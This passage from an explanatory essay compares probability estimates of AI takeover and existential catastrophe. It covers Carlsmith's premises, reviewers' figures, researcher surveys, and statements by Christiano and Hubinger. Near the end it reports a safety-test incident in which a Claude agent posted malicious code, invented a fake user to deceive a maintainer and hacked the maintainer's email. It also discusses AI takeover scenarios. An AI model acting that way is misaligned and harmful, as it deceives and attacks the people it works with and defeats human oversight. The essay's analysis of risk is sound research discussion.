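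A list of premises can also omit ways a catastrophe could happen. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares would add more. Carlsmith doubts that the missing cases are a large share of the total, because the later premises have to hold in almost any scenario where AI permanently disempowers people. This seems right for takeover, but it doesn't cover catastrophes that people cause using obedient AI, which Carlsmith deliberately excludes.

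### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, also invited twelve other people to review the report and give their own numbers. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. Several reviewers have appeared earlier in the argument. Thorstad gave the lowest estimate and Soares the highest, while Tarsney's was 3.5%. Here are two of the most distant sets of answers beside Carlsmith's and the superforecasters':

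| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can be built | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Power-seeking, $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Full disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

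Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agreed about whether people could build such systems by 2070, so better evidence about the pace of AI progress would have done little to reduce their disagreement. They differed by a factor of 750 on the third premise and 190 on the fifth. Kokotajlo's overall figure is well above 44%, the product of his separate answers. Like Soares, he was worried about the multi-stage fallacy.

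The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the next two. They expected people to build these systems and have trouble aligning them, but thought people would nearly always contain the damage. Their 40% for the last premise is partly a view about ethics, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on that. He moved his estimates only somewhat towards theirs, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on questions about the distant future is short.

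The same project also asked about existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. The later deadline and the assumption that AGI arrives both raise the figure, so it doesn't contradict their 1%.

### Surveys

The most widely quoted survey asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI progress was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of power for humanity as a whole. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers.

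The 5% matches Carlsmith's original total, but the two figures measure different things. The survey question had no deadline and covered any cause, including war between states armed with AI, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and people gradually giving up control without any AI trying to take it. A researcher could therefore answer 5% and still reject the power-seeking argument completely.

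Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the question's framing promotes alarming answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey used four versions of the question, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. So the result doesn't depend on one choice of words, though all four versions asked about extinction or something similar. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers could describe their worries freely, extinction wasn't the main one. Both results can be true, since few people who think a disaster has a 5% chance would name it as their main concern.

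The estimate also depends heavily on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, and the organisers had also changed the question to ask about unimpeded AI development.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question as the researchers. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their 10% estimate adds little independent evidence. But the study also asked each model to choose the most likely main cause from four options, one of which was loss of control over AI. Asking researchers the same thing would show how much of their 5% estimate comes from the risk this argument describes.

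A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked in May and June 2026 about a much smaller disaster. It asked for the probability of AI "causing the deaths of at least 50 people or $100 billion in damages" by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. An AI-controlled aircraft that crashed through ordinary error could meet this condition, so the answers are very weak evidence about takeover. Even the financial threshold is only a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The superforecasters' high figure is still consistent with the earlier project, in which they expected serious trouble from AI but not permanent defeat.

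### Christiano and Hubinger

Christiano's recent estimates address the argument more closely. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth. By his definition, a president would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk at about 50% if companies developed AI as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow them down.

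Days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development didn't slow. If takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises together give about 10%, over a period that runs until 2070. The comparison is rough, because Christiano's 10% seems to allow for some slowing down and his one-in-three doesn't, but it suggests that he is more worried than Carlsmith was in 2021 about what such systems would do, as well as about how soon they will arrive.

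His reasons include rapid recent progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. He also worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help. Field describes his example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public site during a safety test. The agent invented a second user to persuade the project's human maintainer to accept the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. The incident is evidence that models will deceive people to finish a task, but it doesn't directly support any particular probability of takeover.

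Christiano has also estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that, within a year, misaligned AI will stop people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). This covers more than takeover, since an AI that tried to take control and failed could still kill many people.

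Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who considers most current models pretty well aligned, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans within a decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives no breakdown by cause. His estimate could include cases where people use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, which isn't AI takeover, and it excludes any takeover that people survive.
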